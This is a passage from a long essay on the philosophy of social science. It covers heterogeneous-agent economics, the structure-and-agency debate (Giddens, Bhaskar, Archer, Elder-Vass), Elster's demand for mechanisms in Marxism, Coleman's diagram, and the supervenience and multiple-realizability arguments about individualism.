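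In the last model, higher wages account for 51% of the rise in consumption and government transfers for 32%, because the government pays less interest on its debt and passes on the savings. Changes in other returns subtract 2%. *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK* adds costs of adjusting investment and still finds that indirect effects dominate, though less of the rise comes through wages and more through financial wealth.

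The 2018 paper also makes a simpler comparison that is more relevant to the defence of idealisations. Suppose there is no government debt or capital, and 30% of households spend whatever they earn. These households ignore the cut in interest rates, so its direct effect is only about 70% as large as with a representative agent. But because they spend all their extra income, each increase in spending raises incomes and leads to more spending, which multiplies the direct effect by 1/0.7 in total. The two changes cancel out, and consumption rises by exactly as much as with a representative agent.

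So a representative-agent model can be right about the total effect and wrong about how people bring it about. That error might not matter to a central banker who only wants to know how far to cut rates, but it is a serious problem for anyone who offers the model as microfoundations. The mechanism also matters for policy whenever the cancellation fails. If most of the effect comes through jobs and government payments, a central bank can't predict it without knowing how the labour market works and what the government will do with the money it saves.

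These models are much more individualist in substance, because the people in them differ in ways that affect the result. They still contain institutions that nobody in the model created or could change, including a central bank that follows a fixed rule and a government with a budget to balance. This is closer to Agassi's institutional individualism than to Watkins's rock-bottom explanation. Households interact only through markets. Kirman wanted economists to study people who deal directly with one another, spread information and form groups, but the 2018 model includes none of this.

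### What the households have to know

Benjamin Moll, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, has since criticised the assumption of *rational expectations*, which he and most of his colleagues had relied on. Under this assumption, people's forecasts are the best anyone could make if they knew how the economy in the model works. The assumption is fairly easy to build into the 2018 paper's model, because interest rates change once, unexpectedly, and from then on households know the path that wages and returns will follow.

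The difficulty arises when the whole economy faces continuing risks, as it does before a financial crisis. In "The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models" (2025), Moll points out that future wages and interest rates then depend on how wealth is distributed among households. To decide how much to save this month, a family would have to forecast how everyone else's wealth will change. He thinks this is unrealistic. Including this forecasting also makes the models so hard to solve that economists struggle to use them for some of the most important questions, including those about crises.

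A representative agent had to keep track only of its own wealth. When economists put real differences between people back into their models, each person in the model had to know an impossible amount about everyone else's wealth. Hayek had written about a similar problem, and he valued prices because they spare people the need for such knowledge.

Moll wants a replacement for rational expectations that economists can compute, that fits the evidence on what people actually expect, and that is at least partly immune to the Lucas critique. These aims conflict to some extent. Economists could put survey answers about expected inflation into a model, but those answers would probably change if the government changed its policy. Moll also considers models in which people learn from experience. Yang, Wang, Schaab and Moll (2025) have worked on a version in which households learn how prices move from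 the prices themselves, without tracking the distribution of wealth. Both psychologists and economists would need to study whether real households learn in a similar way.

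## Giddens, Bhaskar and Archer on structure and agency (1979 onwards)

The households in these economic models respond to a central bank and a tax system that none of them set up. Similarly, real people grow up with a language, a legal system and an economy that already exist, even though society is the result of what people do. Sociologists call this the problem of structure and agency. *Structure* means lasting social arrangements, and *agency* means people's capacity to act, including to act differently.

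In 1979 two British writers published books that tried to account for both structure and agency. The sociologist Anthony Giddens argued in *Central Problems in Social Theory* that structure exists only in what people do and remember. The philosopher Roy Bhaskar argued in *The Possibility of Naturalism* that structure exists before people act and has causal powers. Margaret Archer, a sociologist who sided with Bhaskar, thought that Giddens had made it impossible to study how structure and agency affect each other.

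### Giddens on rules and resources

Giddens called his view structuration theory and stated it most fully in *The Constitution of Society* (1984). He used "structure" to mean the rules and resources that people draw on when they act. Rules include grammar, etiquette and law, and people can follow many of them without being able to state them. Resources include control over things, such as land and machinery, and authority over other people.

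Giddens's standard example is language. A woman who tells a friend that the bank has closed relies on rules of English that she didn't invent. She also helps to keep those rules in use, although she only meant to warn her friend. Giddens called this the *duality of structure*, meaning that rules are both the means by which people act and a result of what they do. If enough speakers start to use a word differently, the rule for using it changes.

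On this view, structure exists only in people's use of it and their memory of how to use it. Giddens argued that structure enables action as well as constraining it, just as rules of grammar limit what we can say but also make it possible to say anything. He therefore rejected the common picture of structure as the walls of a room, which leave people free to move about inside but stop them from getting out.

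Giddens's account fits resources less well, because a factory still exists when nobody is using it. Giddens replied that buildings and land become resources only through practices such as ownership and employment. That is true, but those practices also leave some people with factories and others without, which affects what each can do later.

### Bhaskar's argument from causal power

Bhaskar founded critical realism. Critical realists hold that scientists discover real structures with causal powers, many of which nobody can observe directly. On Bhaskar's account, people never create society from nothing. It already exists when they act, and their actions either reproduce or change it. People don't marry in order to preserve the nuclear family or go to work in order to preserve capitalism, but their marriages and jobs have that effect. Lewis (2010), in *Structure, Agency, and Emergence in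 Socio-economic Life*, explains that neither structure nor agency has priority on this model. To explain an event, a social scientist has to identify both what people did and the structures that made their actions possible.

This is close to Giddens so far, but Bhaskar also thought that structures are real in their own right. We can't see a magnetic field, but we believe in it because of its effect on iron filings. He argued that we should believe in social structures for the same reason:

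1. Whatever has causal power is real.
2. Social structures have causal power, because they make a difference to what people can do.
3. Therefore social structures are real.

Critics do not usually attack the first premise. Hansson Wahlberg (2014), in *Elder-Vass on the Causal Power of Social Structures*, finds it plausible even though he rejects the realists' case for social structures. The second is much more doubtful. Nobody can cash a cheque without a banking system, but an individualist will say that the customer needs only other people who behave in regular ways. Bhaskar took his idea of causal powers from the philosopher Rom Harré, but Hansson Wahlberg points out that Harré strongly denied that social structures have such powers.

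### Archer's cycle

Archer used the word "conflation" for any theory that merges structure and agency. She thought individualists made structure a mere product of people, and that some holists made people a mere product of structure. Giddens avoided both mistakes, but in her view he made structure and agency so dependent on each other that nobody could separate them to see which affected which. Archer (1995), in *Realist Social Theory*, set out to study their interplay instead. She argued that they have different properties, since a school system can be centralised and a person can't. They also come at different times. A structure exists before the actions that change it, and the changed structure exists only afterwards. She divided this process into a cycle:

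1. *Structural conditioning.* The results of what earlier people did give different groups different interests and opportunities.
2. *Social interaction.* These groups pursue their aims, and compete or bargain with one another. Their situation influences what they do but doesn't determine it.
3. *Structural elaboration.* The outcome, which may be one that nobody wanted, changes the structure or leaves it as it was, and a new cycle begins.

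The framework grew out of Archer's research on education systems, as she recalls in *Contributions to realist social theory*, an interview with Jamie Morgan. In the eighteenth century, churches controlled most schools in both England and France. English critics of church schooling founded rival schools at their own expense, while French reformers used state power to replace the old schools. This left England with a decentralised system and France with a centralised one, so later generations had to seek change in different ways. A French teacher who wanted a new syllabus had to win over the ministry, whereas an English headmaster could often introduce one himself.

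*Spatio-temporality and Social Structure* (2013) describes the difference between Giddens and Archer as one of tense. Giddens holds that structure depends on what people are doing now, while Archer holds that it depends on what people did in the past.

### How fast can a country learn to read?

Archer's best-known example is the literacy campaign that Fidel Castro's government ran in Cuba in 1961. She argued that the speed of such a campaign depends on how many people can already read, because they have to do the teaching. If everyone wants universal literacy and each reader teaches one person to read each year, the share of readers doubles every year until it reaches 100%.

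| Readers at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% | | |
| 80% | 100% | | | | |

Nobody in the first country can shorten the five years by wanting literacy more. Officials who are now dead may have caused the shortage of readers by deciding decades ago not to build schools. But people reduce the shortage each time they teach someone to read. Once half the population can read, there is a teacher for every pupil, and the shortage no longer limits how fast the rest can learn.

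Supko, in *Perspectives on the Cuban Literacy Campaign*, reports that 707,212 people learned to read and write at about a first-grade level within a year, and that illiteracy fell from over 20% to 3.9%. Cuba had the advantage that most people could already read, which gave the organisers plenty of potential teachers. In a country where only 5% could read, the same campaign would have required each reader to teach nineteen others in the year.

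The example is hard to fit into Giddens's definition of structure. The share of people who can read isn't a rule, and it limits what a campaign can achieve whether or not anyone is drawing on it. Giddens could answer that it belongs to what he called a social *system*, meaning the lasting relations and practices that people reproduce. He never claimed that systems exist only at the moment of use, and he wrote at length about unrecognised conditions of action and unintended results. Archer's charge therefore applies better to how he used the word "structure" than to his theory as a whole. Her cycle still has a practical advantage, because a historian who follows it has to ask which conditions existed before anyone tried to change them.

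### Elder-Vass on emergent powers

Archer thought that structures have emergent properties, meaning properties that a whole has because of how its parts are related and that the parts lack on their own. Durkheim had made a similar claim, using bronze and water as examples. Elder-Vass developed the idea in *The Causal Power of Social Structures* (2010), where he contrasted emergent properties with *resultant* ones, which don't depend on how the parts are organised. He counted the liquidity of water as emergent and its mass as resultant.

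By this definition, Archer's best-known example, the share of people who can read, isn't emergent. Hansson Wahlberg notes that Elder-Vass classed demographic distributions as resultant, and this share seems to be a demographic distribution. If the readers moved to different towns and never spoke to one another, they would still be 5% of the population. A social fact can therefore limit what people do without being emergent.

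Organisations are better examples. In his chapter of Zahle and Collin's volume, Elder-Vass considers an orchestra, which can produce harmonious music that the same players couldn't produce without organising themselves. He attributes this power to the orchestra, even though we can explain it by how the players interact when each keeps to a role. He thinks emergent powers can be explained, unlike some believers in emergence. Lewis applies the same reasoning to the division of labour. An economist who explains why specialised workers produce more doesn't explain their organisation away, because her explanation refers to it.

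The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of emergent power in Elder-Vass's work. Some powers belong to organisations as wholes, such as a government's power to introduce a tax, and others belong to individuals because of their place in an organisation. A bank manager's power to dismiss people, which Elder-Vass credits to the firm, is of the second kind. If she resigns on Friday, she can't dismiss a teller on Monday, even though her character and wishes haven't changed.

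Elder-Vass also finds emergent powers in much looser groups. A *norm circle* consists of everyone committed to endorsing and enforcing a particular norm, such as queuing. Someone who has often seen people criticise queue-jumpers expects the same treatment and waits her turn. The critics speak up more readily because they expect others to approve. Elder-Vass therefore thinks that both the circle and the individual critic have a causal influence. He compares this to switching on a torch, where a finger presses the switch but couldn't do so without the rest of the person.

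### The individualist reply

The sociologist Anthony King replied to Archer that structure is nothing more than other people, many of whom lived in the past. In *Against Structure*, he calls her idea of an autonomous structure contradictory and argues that society consists only of individuals and their social relations. He isn't an atomist, though, and wrote in a later book that agency itself "arises in the social relations between humans" (quoted in *where do you go beyond structure and agency*, 2013).

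The appeal to past people explains only part of the case. Their actions may explain why only 5% of a population can read, but not why the campaign then takes five years. It would take just as long if an epidemic had killed most of the readers. The campaign is slow because so few people alive now can read. King can accept this, because it is still a fact about individuals, but it isn't a fact about what any of them wants or believes. An individualist who explains social events only by people's motives will leave it out, and so will get the speed of the campaign wrong.

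Hansson Wahlberg makes the corresponding reply to Elder-Vass, who held that "the company" and "these people, organised in this way" refer to the same thing. If they do, an individualist can agree that the company caused something, because this only means that its organised members caused it. Elder-Vass compared organised people with the same people unorganised, but nobody denies that organisation makes a difference. To show that a company has a power of its own, he would have to hold the people and their relations fixed and show that the company adds something.

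Elder-Vass could say that the company is a further thing, composed of its members but not identical with them. There is some reason to think so, because a company can survive after all its present members have left. But then he could no longer rely on the claim that the two descriptions refer to the same thing, and he would have to show what the further thing does.

His own examples don't show this. Suppose a woman in a queue believes that everyone behind her would support her if she criticised a queue-jumper. She will speak up just as firmly if she is wrong about them. Her belief gives her the confidence, although she probably formed that belief by seeing what people did in other queues. The comparison with the torch fails here because a finger must actually belong to a person to press a switch.

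Hansson Wahlberg argues that when the manager says "You're fired", her words don't cause the dismissal, because saying them *is* dismissing someone, just as saying "I promise" is promising. This is probably right, but the dismissal has effects of its own. A clerk stops the teller's wages and a colleague asks for his keys because they accept the manager's authority. They would ignore a customer who said the same words. People bring about all these effects, but we can't explain why her words lead to them by describing her and her colleagues separately. We have to describe the relations between them.

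Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions. We should hold the members' relations fixed when asking whether a company exists over and above its members and those relations, and Elder-Vass gives us no reason to think it does. To explain why ten workers in a pin factory make far more pins than ten people working alone, we should compare the organised workers with the unorganised ones.

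The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of ontological individualism, but with the concession that many explanations need the relations between people as much as the people themselves. This rules out atomism but, contrary to what Elder-Vass thought, it doesn't refute methodological individualism in general, since Watkins had already included people's relations in his rock-bottom explanations.

Individualists who give this reply must also accept that social arrangements affect the people who live under them, which many writers call downward causation. The philosopher Daniel Little argues in *Downward causation* (2018) that this is compatible with ontological individualism, and Keith Sawyer's "non-reductive individualism" combines similar claims. In his chapter of Zahle and Collin's volume, Little gives the example of academic tenure, which constrains what professors do although it depends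 entirely on the actions and thoughts of people in universities. He adds that nobody deals directly with a national tax system, only with letters from tax offices, visits from assessors and demands from auditors. Hansson Wahlberg takes Elder-Vass's talk of downward causation to mean only that several related people affect one person, which no individualist needs to deny.

A structure can have causal power in this sense without being an agent. Mouzelis, in *Social Causation*, accepts that structures have causal powers but argues that these differ from the powers of actors. A shortage of readers can slow a literacy campaign without anyone intending it to. Elder-Vass credits a queue with an emergent power, because it gives people access to a service one at a time and so reduces conflict, but nobody thinks the queue aims to do this. Showing that a bank's organisation affects what happens is therefore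 not enough to show that the bank has aims of its own.

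## Elster and the demand for mechanisms in Marxism and sociology (1981 onwards)

Marxists have often explained institutions by what they do for capitalists. On one such view, schools teach punctuality and obedience because employers need punctual, obedient workers. This is a *functional explanation*, which explains something by its effects, as Durkheim's account of punishment does. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Jon Elster objected that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor". If no employer designed the schools, we need to know how employers' needs came to influence what teachers do.

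Elster was one of the analytical Marxists, along with the philosopher G. A. Cohen and the economist John Roemer. According to Levine, Sober and Wright's *Marxism and Methodological Individualism* (1987), they thought that Marx's claims about the world were distinctive but his method was not. In *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), Elster tried to restate in individualist terms whatever he thought worth keeping in Marx. In a passage quoted in Mandel's hostile *How To Make No Sense of Marx* (1989), he said that a social explanation should have three tiers. It should explain people's beliefs and desires by their causes, their actions by those beliefs and desires, and social outcomes by those actions, but the claim about schools does none of these.

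### When an effect can explain its cause

Elster didn't reject every functional explanation. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he held that we can explain a pattern of behaviour by its function for a group only if it meets five conditions:

1. The behaviour has a certain effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who behave in this way don't intend the effect.
4. The members of the group don't realise that the behaviour produces it.
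5. The effect keeps the behaviour going, through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

The third and fourth conditions exclude cases in which somebody acts to get the benefit, because people's intentions explain those. Most functional explanations fail the fifth condition. One of the few that might pass concerns firms that set prices by rules of thumb. Suppose some firms happen to use a rule that raises their profits, without knowing that it does. They grow faster than their rivals and buy some of them, so the rule spreads through the industry. Its effect on profits has kept it in use, although nobody chose it for that reason.

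### Why firms would hire the unemployed

Marxists also claimed that capitalists keep a reserve of unemployed workers to hold wages down. Unemployment probably does hold wages down, which benefits employers. But as Heath explains in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, to maintain this reserve each firm would have to stop hiring while extra workers still brought in more than they cost.

An invented example shows why no firm would do this. Suppose there are 100 firms, each with 100 workers who earn £200 a week, and 1,000 people are unemployed. Any firm could hire ten more workers, who would cost £2,000 a week and produce goods worth £2,500. But each time a firm hires ten people, the reserve shrinks and everyone's wage rises by 10 pence a week.

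The first firm to hire gains £500 and pays its 110 workers £11 more in total, so it is £489 better off. The other 99 firms each pay £10 more, or £990 between them, so capitalists as a whole lose £501. The table gives the change in one firm's weekly profit.

| | No other firm hires | All the other firms hire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm hires | +£489 | −£600 |
| This firm doesn't hire | 0 | −£990 |

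Each firm does better by hiring, whatever the others do. So they all hire, the reserve disappears, and each firm ends up £600 a week worse off. Low wages make hiring more attractive, so they shrink the reserve, whereas the feedback Elster asked for would maintain it.

A single company that owned all 100 firms would leave the unemployed without work, because it would bear the whole £501 loss. An employers' association that could punish its members might do the same. But then the explanation depends on what particular people intended and did, and a Marxist needs evidence that they did it. Marx's own main explanation in *Capital* avoids this problem, because he thought that firms compete by replacing workers with machines, so each adds to unemployment while pursuing its own profit.

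### Why workers might not revolt

Workers have the same difficulty with revolution. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often have no incentive to promote it, since they benefit from other people's efforts. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple game-theoretic model of this problem. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Heath credits this model with reviving methodological individualism in the 1980s, after the fear of totalitarianism that had motivated Hayek and Popper had faded.

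Suppose that life after a successful revolution would be worth 100 to every worker, including those who stayed at home, and that the danger of taking part costs 20. (These numbers are also invented.)

| | Enough others join | Too few others join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This worker joins | 80 | −20 |
| This worker stays at home | 100 | 0 |

Staying at home is better by 20 in both columns. A self-interested worker would join only if his own presence raised the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points, and one worker among thousands has nowhere near that much effect. If all the workers reason this way, they all get 0 when they could have had 80.

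But revolutions do sometimes happen, so some people must have other motives, and Elster considered solidarity. If a worker values standing beside his comrades at 30, provided enough of them turn up, the 80 in the table becomes 110. He will then join only if he expects the others to. A Marxist who wants to predict a revolution therefore has to find out what workers expect one another to do, and can't infer this from their class interest.

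### Cohen on evidence without a mechanism

Cohen had defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He took Marx to hold that economic arrangements exist because they help a society's productive power to grow. In his reply to Elster, he agreed that some mechanism must connect the benefit to what it explains. People might see the benefit and act to get it, or competition might eliminate those who lack it. But he thought we could have good reason to accept a functional claim before knowing the mechanism. Before Darwin, naturalists had plenty of evidence that animals have many features because they are useful, although they knew nothing of natural selection.

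The evidence Cohen had in mind would support a general law. For the reserve of workers, the law might be that there is unemployment wherever it would hold wages down. We could test this by comparing economies in which employers bargain over wages with economies in which the state fixes them, so that unemployment can't lower them. If we found a large reserve in the first kind and not in the second, that would give some support to the functional claim.

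According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, Elster replied that a third factor could produce such a pattern. Suppose that where unions are weak, employers can bargain wages down and governments feel little pressure to create jobs. Unemployment would then occur where it lowers wages, even if its effect on wages did nothing to preserve it.

This is a real danger, but it applies to every causal claim. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how, because they could compare patients who took it with similar patients who didn't. Comparisons that allow for union strength could reduce the danger here too. So Cohen is right that we don't always need to know the mechanism before we accept a causal claim.

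Elster still has the stronger case against most of the explanations he criticised. Naturalists could examine thousands of species, whereas Marxists had few independent societies to compare and seldom compared them. We also have a positive reason to doubt the explanation of the reserve army of labour, since firms have an incentive to hire.

In 1984 the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published a model that provides a plausible mechanism. In the model, employers can't watch their workers all the time, and a worker who could find an equally good job the day after being dismissed would have little reason not to slack. Each employer therefore pays enough to make the job worth keeping. When all employers do this, labour costs too much for them to want to hire everyone, and the fear of unemployment keeps workers at their tasks. An unemployed worker who offers to work for less doesn't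 get the job, because the employer expects him to slack.

If unemployment falls in this model, employers have to pay more to prevent slacking, so they hire fewer people and unemployment rises again. Unemployment persists partly because of its effect on workers, without any firm making a sacrifice for its class. That is close to what Marxists had claimed, and it shows that Cohen's hope that a mechanism would be found later was reasonable. But my invented firms differ from the firms in this model only in what they know about their workers, and we couldn't have seen that this mattered without asking what each firm has to gain.

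### Four positions on what can explain

Levine and colleagues accepted Elster's demand for mechanisms but rejected his individualism. They classified views of social explanation by whether they allow relations between individuals to explain anything, and whether they allow facts about groups, classes or whole economies to explain things in a way that can't be reduced to facts about individuals.

| | Relations between individuals don't explain | Relations between individuals do explain |
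| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts about social wholes are reducible | Atomism | Methodological individualism |
| Facts about social wholes are irreducible | Radical holism | Anti-reductionism |

They used "methodological individualism" to mean the claim that individuals and their relations best explain every social phenomenon, rather than a rule for researchers. They doubted that anyone held atomism or radical holism in a pure form, but thought that people often mistook their opponents for atomists or radical holists.

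Atomism may explain why a worker obeys her boss, but it doesn't explain why she loses her job if she refuses. An atomist can say that she obeys only because she *believes* he will dismiss her otherwise, and a belief is a state of one person. But her losing the job depends on other people's relations to the boss, as it did when the bank manager dismissed a teller.

Radical holists believe that individuals make no difference to how social wholes behave. Nichter (2004), in *Interrogations #5*, a set of students' comments on a book version of the article, calls this view a straw man. He suggests that somebody could reject radical holism and still attribute beliefs to groups, if attributing beliefs is only a way of predicting behaviour. Wright, who taught the course, answered that a realist would also require any intention a group has to be part of a mechanism that produces the group's actions.

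Levine, Sober and Wright preferred anti-reductionism, mainly because many different arrangements of individuals can produce the same social fact, an argument already familiar from the philosophy of mind. They still urged Marxists to look for microfoundations. Wright told his students that microfoundations can help when researchers find something a theory didn't lead them to expect, because they may identify what produced it.

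### Coleman's diagram

In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman drew a diagram that many sociologists have used to explain what microfoundations require. It has two social facts at the top, joined by an arrow from left to right, and two facts about individuals at the bottom. People call it Coleman's boat because the other three arrows form a hull below the top one.

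Coleman's example was Weber's thesis about Protestantism and capitalism. The top arrow runs from Protestant doctrine to capitalism, and represents the claim that one helped to cause the other. The remaining arrows represent how it did so:

1. *Down, from doctrine to individuals' values.* Calvinists, as Weber described them, came to value steady success in their work as a sign that God had chosen to save them.
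2. *Across, from values to behaviour.* A merchant with these values works hard, keeps careful accounts and disapproves of luxury. He puts his profits back into the business because he won't spend them on himself.
3. *Up, from behaviour to capitalism.* The actions of many such people together change how the economy works.

The third arrow is usually the hardest. Coleman complained that Weber hadn't shown how individuals' conduct combined to produce capitalism. If every family in a country worked hard and saved, the result might only be many prosperous family workshops. Capitalism requires some people to hire and others to work for wages, so adding up similar attitudes isn't enough to explain it.

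Weber did supply part of the answer. He described a young man in the cloth trade who chooses his weavers carefully, supervises them closely and sells large quantities at low prices. His competitors must copy him or go out of business, whether or not they share his religion. This explains how the conduct of a few people could change a whole trade, but not where all the wage workers came from.

Under the diagram, anyone who asserts the top arrow must also supply the other three. But Coleman didn't insist that every explanation reach individual people. He thought an explanation was good enough if it was useful for the kind of intervention it was meant to guide, and he counted corporations among the actors in his theory. One could therefore put firms at the bottom of the diagram and an industry at the top. Coleman's requirement is much looser than Watkins's and doesn't exclude group agents.

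### Different questions about the same event

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel argued in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) that whether an explanation is good depends on the question being asked. He used the story of a priest who asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton told him why he robs banks instead of, say, grocery shops.

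Questions about unemployment are easy to confuse in the same way. Suppose twelve people apply for ten jobs. Ben's better references might explain why Ann is out of work and he is not. But references don't explain why two of the twelve are out of work, because if Ann's had been better, someone else would have been out of work instead.

Garfinkel also argued, much as Miller did about the shots in Berlin, that too much detail can mislead. A rabbit dies because it comes within reach of a particular fox at a particular moment. But if there are so many foxes that another would soon have caught it, the size of the fox population explains its death better than the encounter with that fox does.

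An individualist can reply, as with the bank's low reserve, that there are ten jobs because employers decided to hire ten people. But someone who wants to know why there are too few jobs may have a complete answer before she knows anything about the applicants' or employers' motives, and that counts against the methodological rule.

In *Methodological Individualism and Methodological Localism* (Little, Bulle and Di Iorio), the philosopher Daniel Little recalls that in 1986 he required an account of microfoundations for every claim that a social fact has causal powers. By the 2000s he thought this too strict, because many convincing explanations in history and sociology don't meet it. He now asks only that researchers be confident that microfoundations exist.

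One of Little's examples is a system of tax collection that makes local collectors prone to corruption. If there is good evidence that the system has this effect in many different societies, a historian can cite it as the cause of something else without describing any collector's motives. Little compares this to engineering, where we can explain a bridge's collapse by the properties of its steel without deriving those properties from fundamental physics. He therefore rejects the view, which he associates with Coleman's diagram, that a sociologist must always derive social outcomes from what individuals do.

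As Little recognises, his new requirement amounts to ontological individualism, so it can't help us tell good explanations from bad ones. Everyone can be confident that *some* facts about individuals underlie unemployment, but that doesn't settle Elster's doubt about whether unemployment persists because it benefits employers. The evidence from many societies is what matters in the tax example, and Cohen would have asked for it too. When we have such evidence, Little is right that the historian can stop. Otherwise, working out what individuals would do is often the best test available.

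### The fall in crime

Violent crime in the United States fell steeply in the 1990s. Researchers suggested many causes, including more police, longer sentences, the declining popularity of crack cocaine and a smaller share of young men in the population. Heath uses their debate to show how much we can learn without microfoundations. For example, New York and San Francisco adopted very different methods of policing, but crime fell by a similar amount in both. This counts against the idea that New York's methods were responsible, and we can see that without knowing what any criminal was thinking.

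Suppose the explanation had been the change in population. In an invented example, a city of a million people has 100,000 young men. They commit 10 violent crimes a year per thousand, and everyone else commits 1 per thousand, for a total of 1,900. If the number of young men falls to 80,000 and the city stays the same size, the total falls by about 9%, to 1,720. The calculation is the same whether the men robbed for drugs or fought over insults, as long as the rates don't change.

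The actual fall was much larger. The economist Steven Levitt (2004) put the drop in the murder rate between 1991 and 2001 at 43% and concluded that changes in the age of the population explained little of it. He attributed it instead to other causes, including more police and more people in prison. This doesn't weaken Heath's argument, since Levitt also relied mostly on statistics.

But the example of prison shows where statistics about totals may not be enough. More imprisonment could reduce crime by frightening people who might offend, or by keeping offenders locked up. A government considering a longer sentence for a crime that people mostly commit when young needs to know which effect is at work. If prison works by keeping offenders locked up, the extra years will prevent few crimes, because by then most of the prisoners would have stopped offending anyway. Researchers can try to tell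 the two effects apart by checking whether crime falls after a longer sentence is announced but before anyone has served the extra years. They would still learn about the mechanism from statistics, as Heath suggests often happens.

### Mechanisms without rational choice

Because Elster relied on game theory, many people came to think that methodological individualists must accept rational choice theory, the view that people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences. Elster encouraged this belief by treating the theory as a consequence of individualism. Heath objects that it doesn't follow. Weber had distinguished between explaining social phenomena by people's actions and choosing a particular model of action. An individualist could just as well use Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, in which people coordinate by trying to reach an understanding with one another. Standard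 models of the prisoner's dilemma leave out such discussion.

Elster also assumed that rational people value actions only as means to further ends. As Heath points out, some versions of decision theory allow preferences about actions themselves. The worker who wants to stand beside his comrades has such a preference, and a theorist can include it in the payoff table. By 2009 Elster himself was criticising economists for expecting too much of rational choice theory.

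Mechanisms don't have to involve reasons. Heath discusses data showing that step-parents are far more likely than biological parents to kill very young children in their care. Almost every parent gets angry or exhausted, so these motives can't explain the difference. One hypothesis is that the sight of a small child inhibits aggression, and that this effect is stronger when the child is one's own, though people don't notice it. If psychologists confirmed this, they would have found a mechanism in individuals, but not one that satisfies Weber's rule.

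## Supervenience and Pettit's two axes (1981–2013)

Levine, Sober and Wright denied that facts about social wholes reduce to facts about individuals, but they didn't think classes exist apart from people. Since about 1980, philosophers had been looking for a precise way to say that individuals fix every social fact even if no theory about individuals can replace the theories of social science. They borrowed supervenience from the philosophy of mind, where people had used it to say that the state of someone's brain fixes what she thinks, without claiming that psychology reduces to brain science. Graham Macdonald and Philip Pettit applied it to institutions in *Semantics and Social Science* (1981).

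### Local and global supervenience

One set of properties supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* describes determination as the converse, meaning that if two things are the same in the second set of properties, they must be the same in the first. For example, a football club can't turn into a golf club unless its members change some of their beliefs or their relations to one another.

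Supervenience has a local and a global form. Let I stand for individual properties, such as beliefs and movements, and S for social properties, such as being a mayor. A "world" is a complete way things could have been.

- *Local supervenience:* for any x in world w and any y in world v, if x and y have the same I-properties, they have the same S-properties.
- *Global supervenience:* for any worlds w and v, if w and v have the same pattern of I-properties and relations, they have the same pattern of S-properties.

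The philosopher Gregory Currie defended the global form in "Individualism and Global Supervenience" (1984). The local form is false of many social properties, because what someone is socially depends on other people. Suppose two women in different towns each believe they have been elected mayor and give the same victory speech. The first was elected, but a prankster lied to the second, who isn't mayor because most of her neighbours voted for her opponent.

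Local supervenience fails for groups as well as for single people. Five people who meet and vote to raise parking charges may be a town council, or they may have been tricked into thinking they are one, and facts about those five alone don't determine which. Global supervenience avoids this problem because it also covers the voters. If everyone in two worlds thinks and does the same things, and has the same relations to everyone else, then the same people are mayors in both. The individual facts have to include past ones, since today's mayor holds office because of last month's votes.

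Leuenberger (2009), in *What Is Global Supervenience?*, describes global supervenience roughly as the distribution of one class of properties fully fixing the distribution of another. But two worlds can have "the same distribution" in more than one sense. Suppose two worlds each contain one calm person and one nervous person, and the calm one is mayor in the first world while the nervous one is mayor in the second. If we compare the individual and social patterns separately, the worlds match, because each has one calm person, one nervous person and one mayor. An individualist needs a stricter version, in which any pairing of the people in two worlds that matches their individual properties and relations must also match their social properties.

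The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought that global supervenience was too weak to show that one thing really depends on another. His objection was about minds, but it can be adapted to banks. Two worlds could be exactly alike except that a fisherman in Norway hums a different tune in each. Global supervenience only constrains worlds that are alike in every individual respect, so it allows one of these worlds to have banks and the other to have none. Paull and Sider (1992), in *In Defense of Global Supervenience*, argue that Kim's arguments are unsound. An individualist can reply by imagining both worlds without the fisherman but otherwise unchanged. They would then be alike in every individual respect, so either both would have banks or neither would. To maintain that only one of the original worlds had banks, we would have to believe that its banks existed only because of the fisherman's tune.

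This reply makes global supervenience look strong enough to express ontological individualism, although Epstein later denied that social facts supervene on individuals even globally.

### Many ways to be a church

Harold Kincaid in 1986 and Keith Sawyer in 2002 argued that a theory about individuals usually can't replace a social theory, even if social properties supervene on individual ones. They relied on *multiple realizability*, the possibility that many different arrangements of individuals produce the same social property.

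The argument assumes an account of reduction that comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Suppose a sociologist's theory is that strict churches keep more of their members. To reduce it to a theory about individuals, someone has to do two things:

1. Find a *bridge law* that links "church" to a description of individuals that is true of all churches and nothing else, and not just by coincidence.
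2. Deduce the claim about strict churches from the theory about individuals together with the bridge laws.

Holists mostly attack the first step. Sawyer pointed out that people in different cultures can form a church in very different ways. One church may be a bishop with a cathedral and 10,000 parishioners, and another eight friends who read the Bible aloud in a flat. Kincaid made the same point about revolutions, bureaucracies and peer groups. The bridge law for "church" would therefore have to link the term to a long and perhaps endless list of alternative arrangements of people, which Sawyer called a "wild disjunction". We couldn't use the law to predict anything about a new kind of church, because it wouldn't apply to that kind until we added it to the list.

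The philosopher Jerry Fodor had used the same argument against reducing economics to physics. His example was Gresham's law, which is about money. People have paid with strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically.

But they have something in common if we describe what the people involved think. In each case someone accepts a thing he may have no use for because he expects others to accept it from him, which is how Menger explained money. So a disjunction that is wild in physics may be orderly in a theory about individuals.

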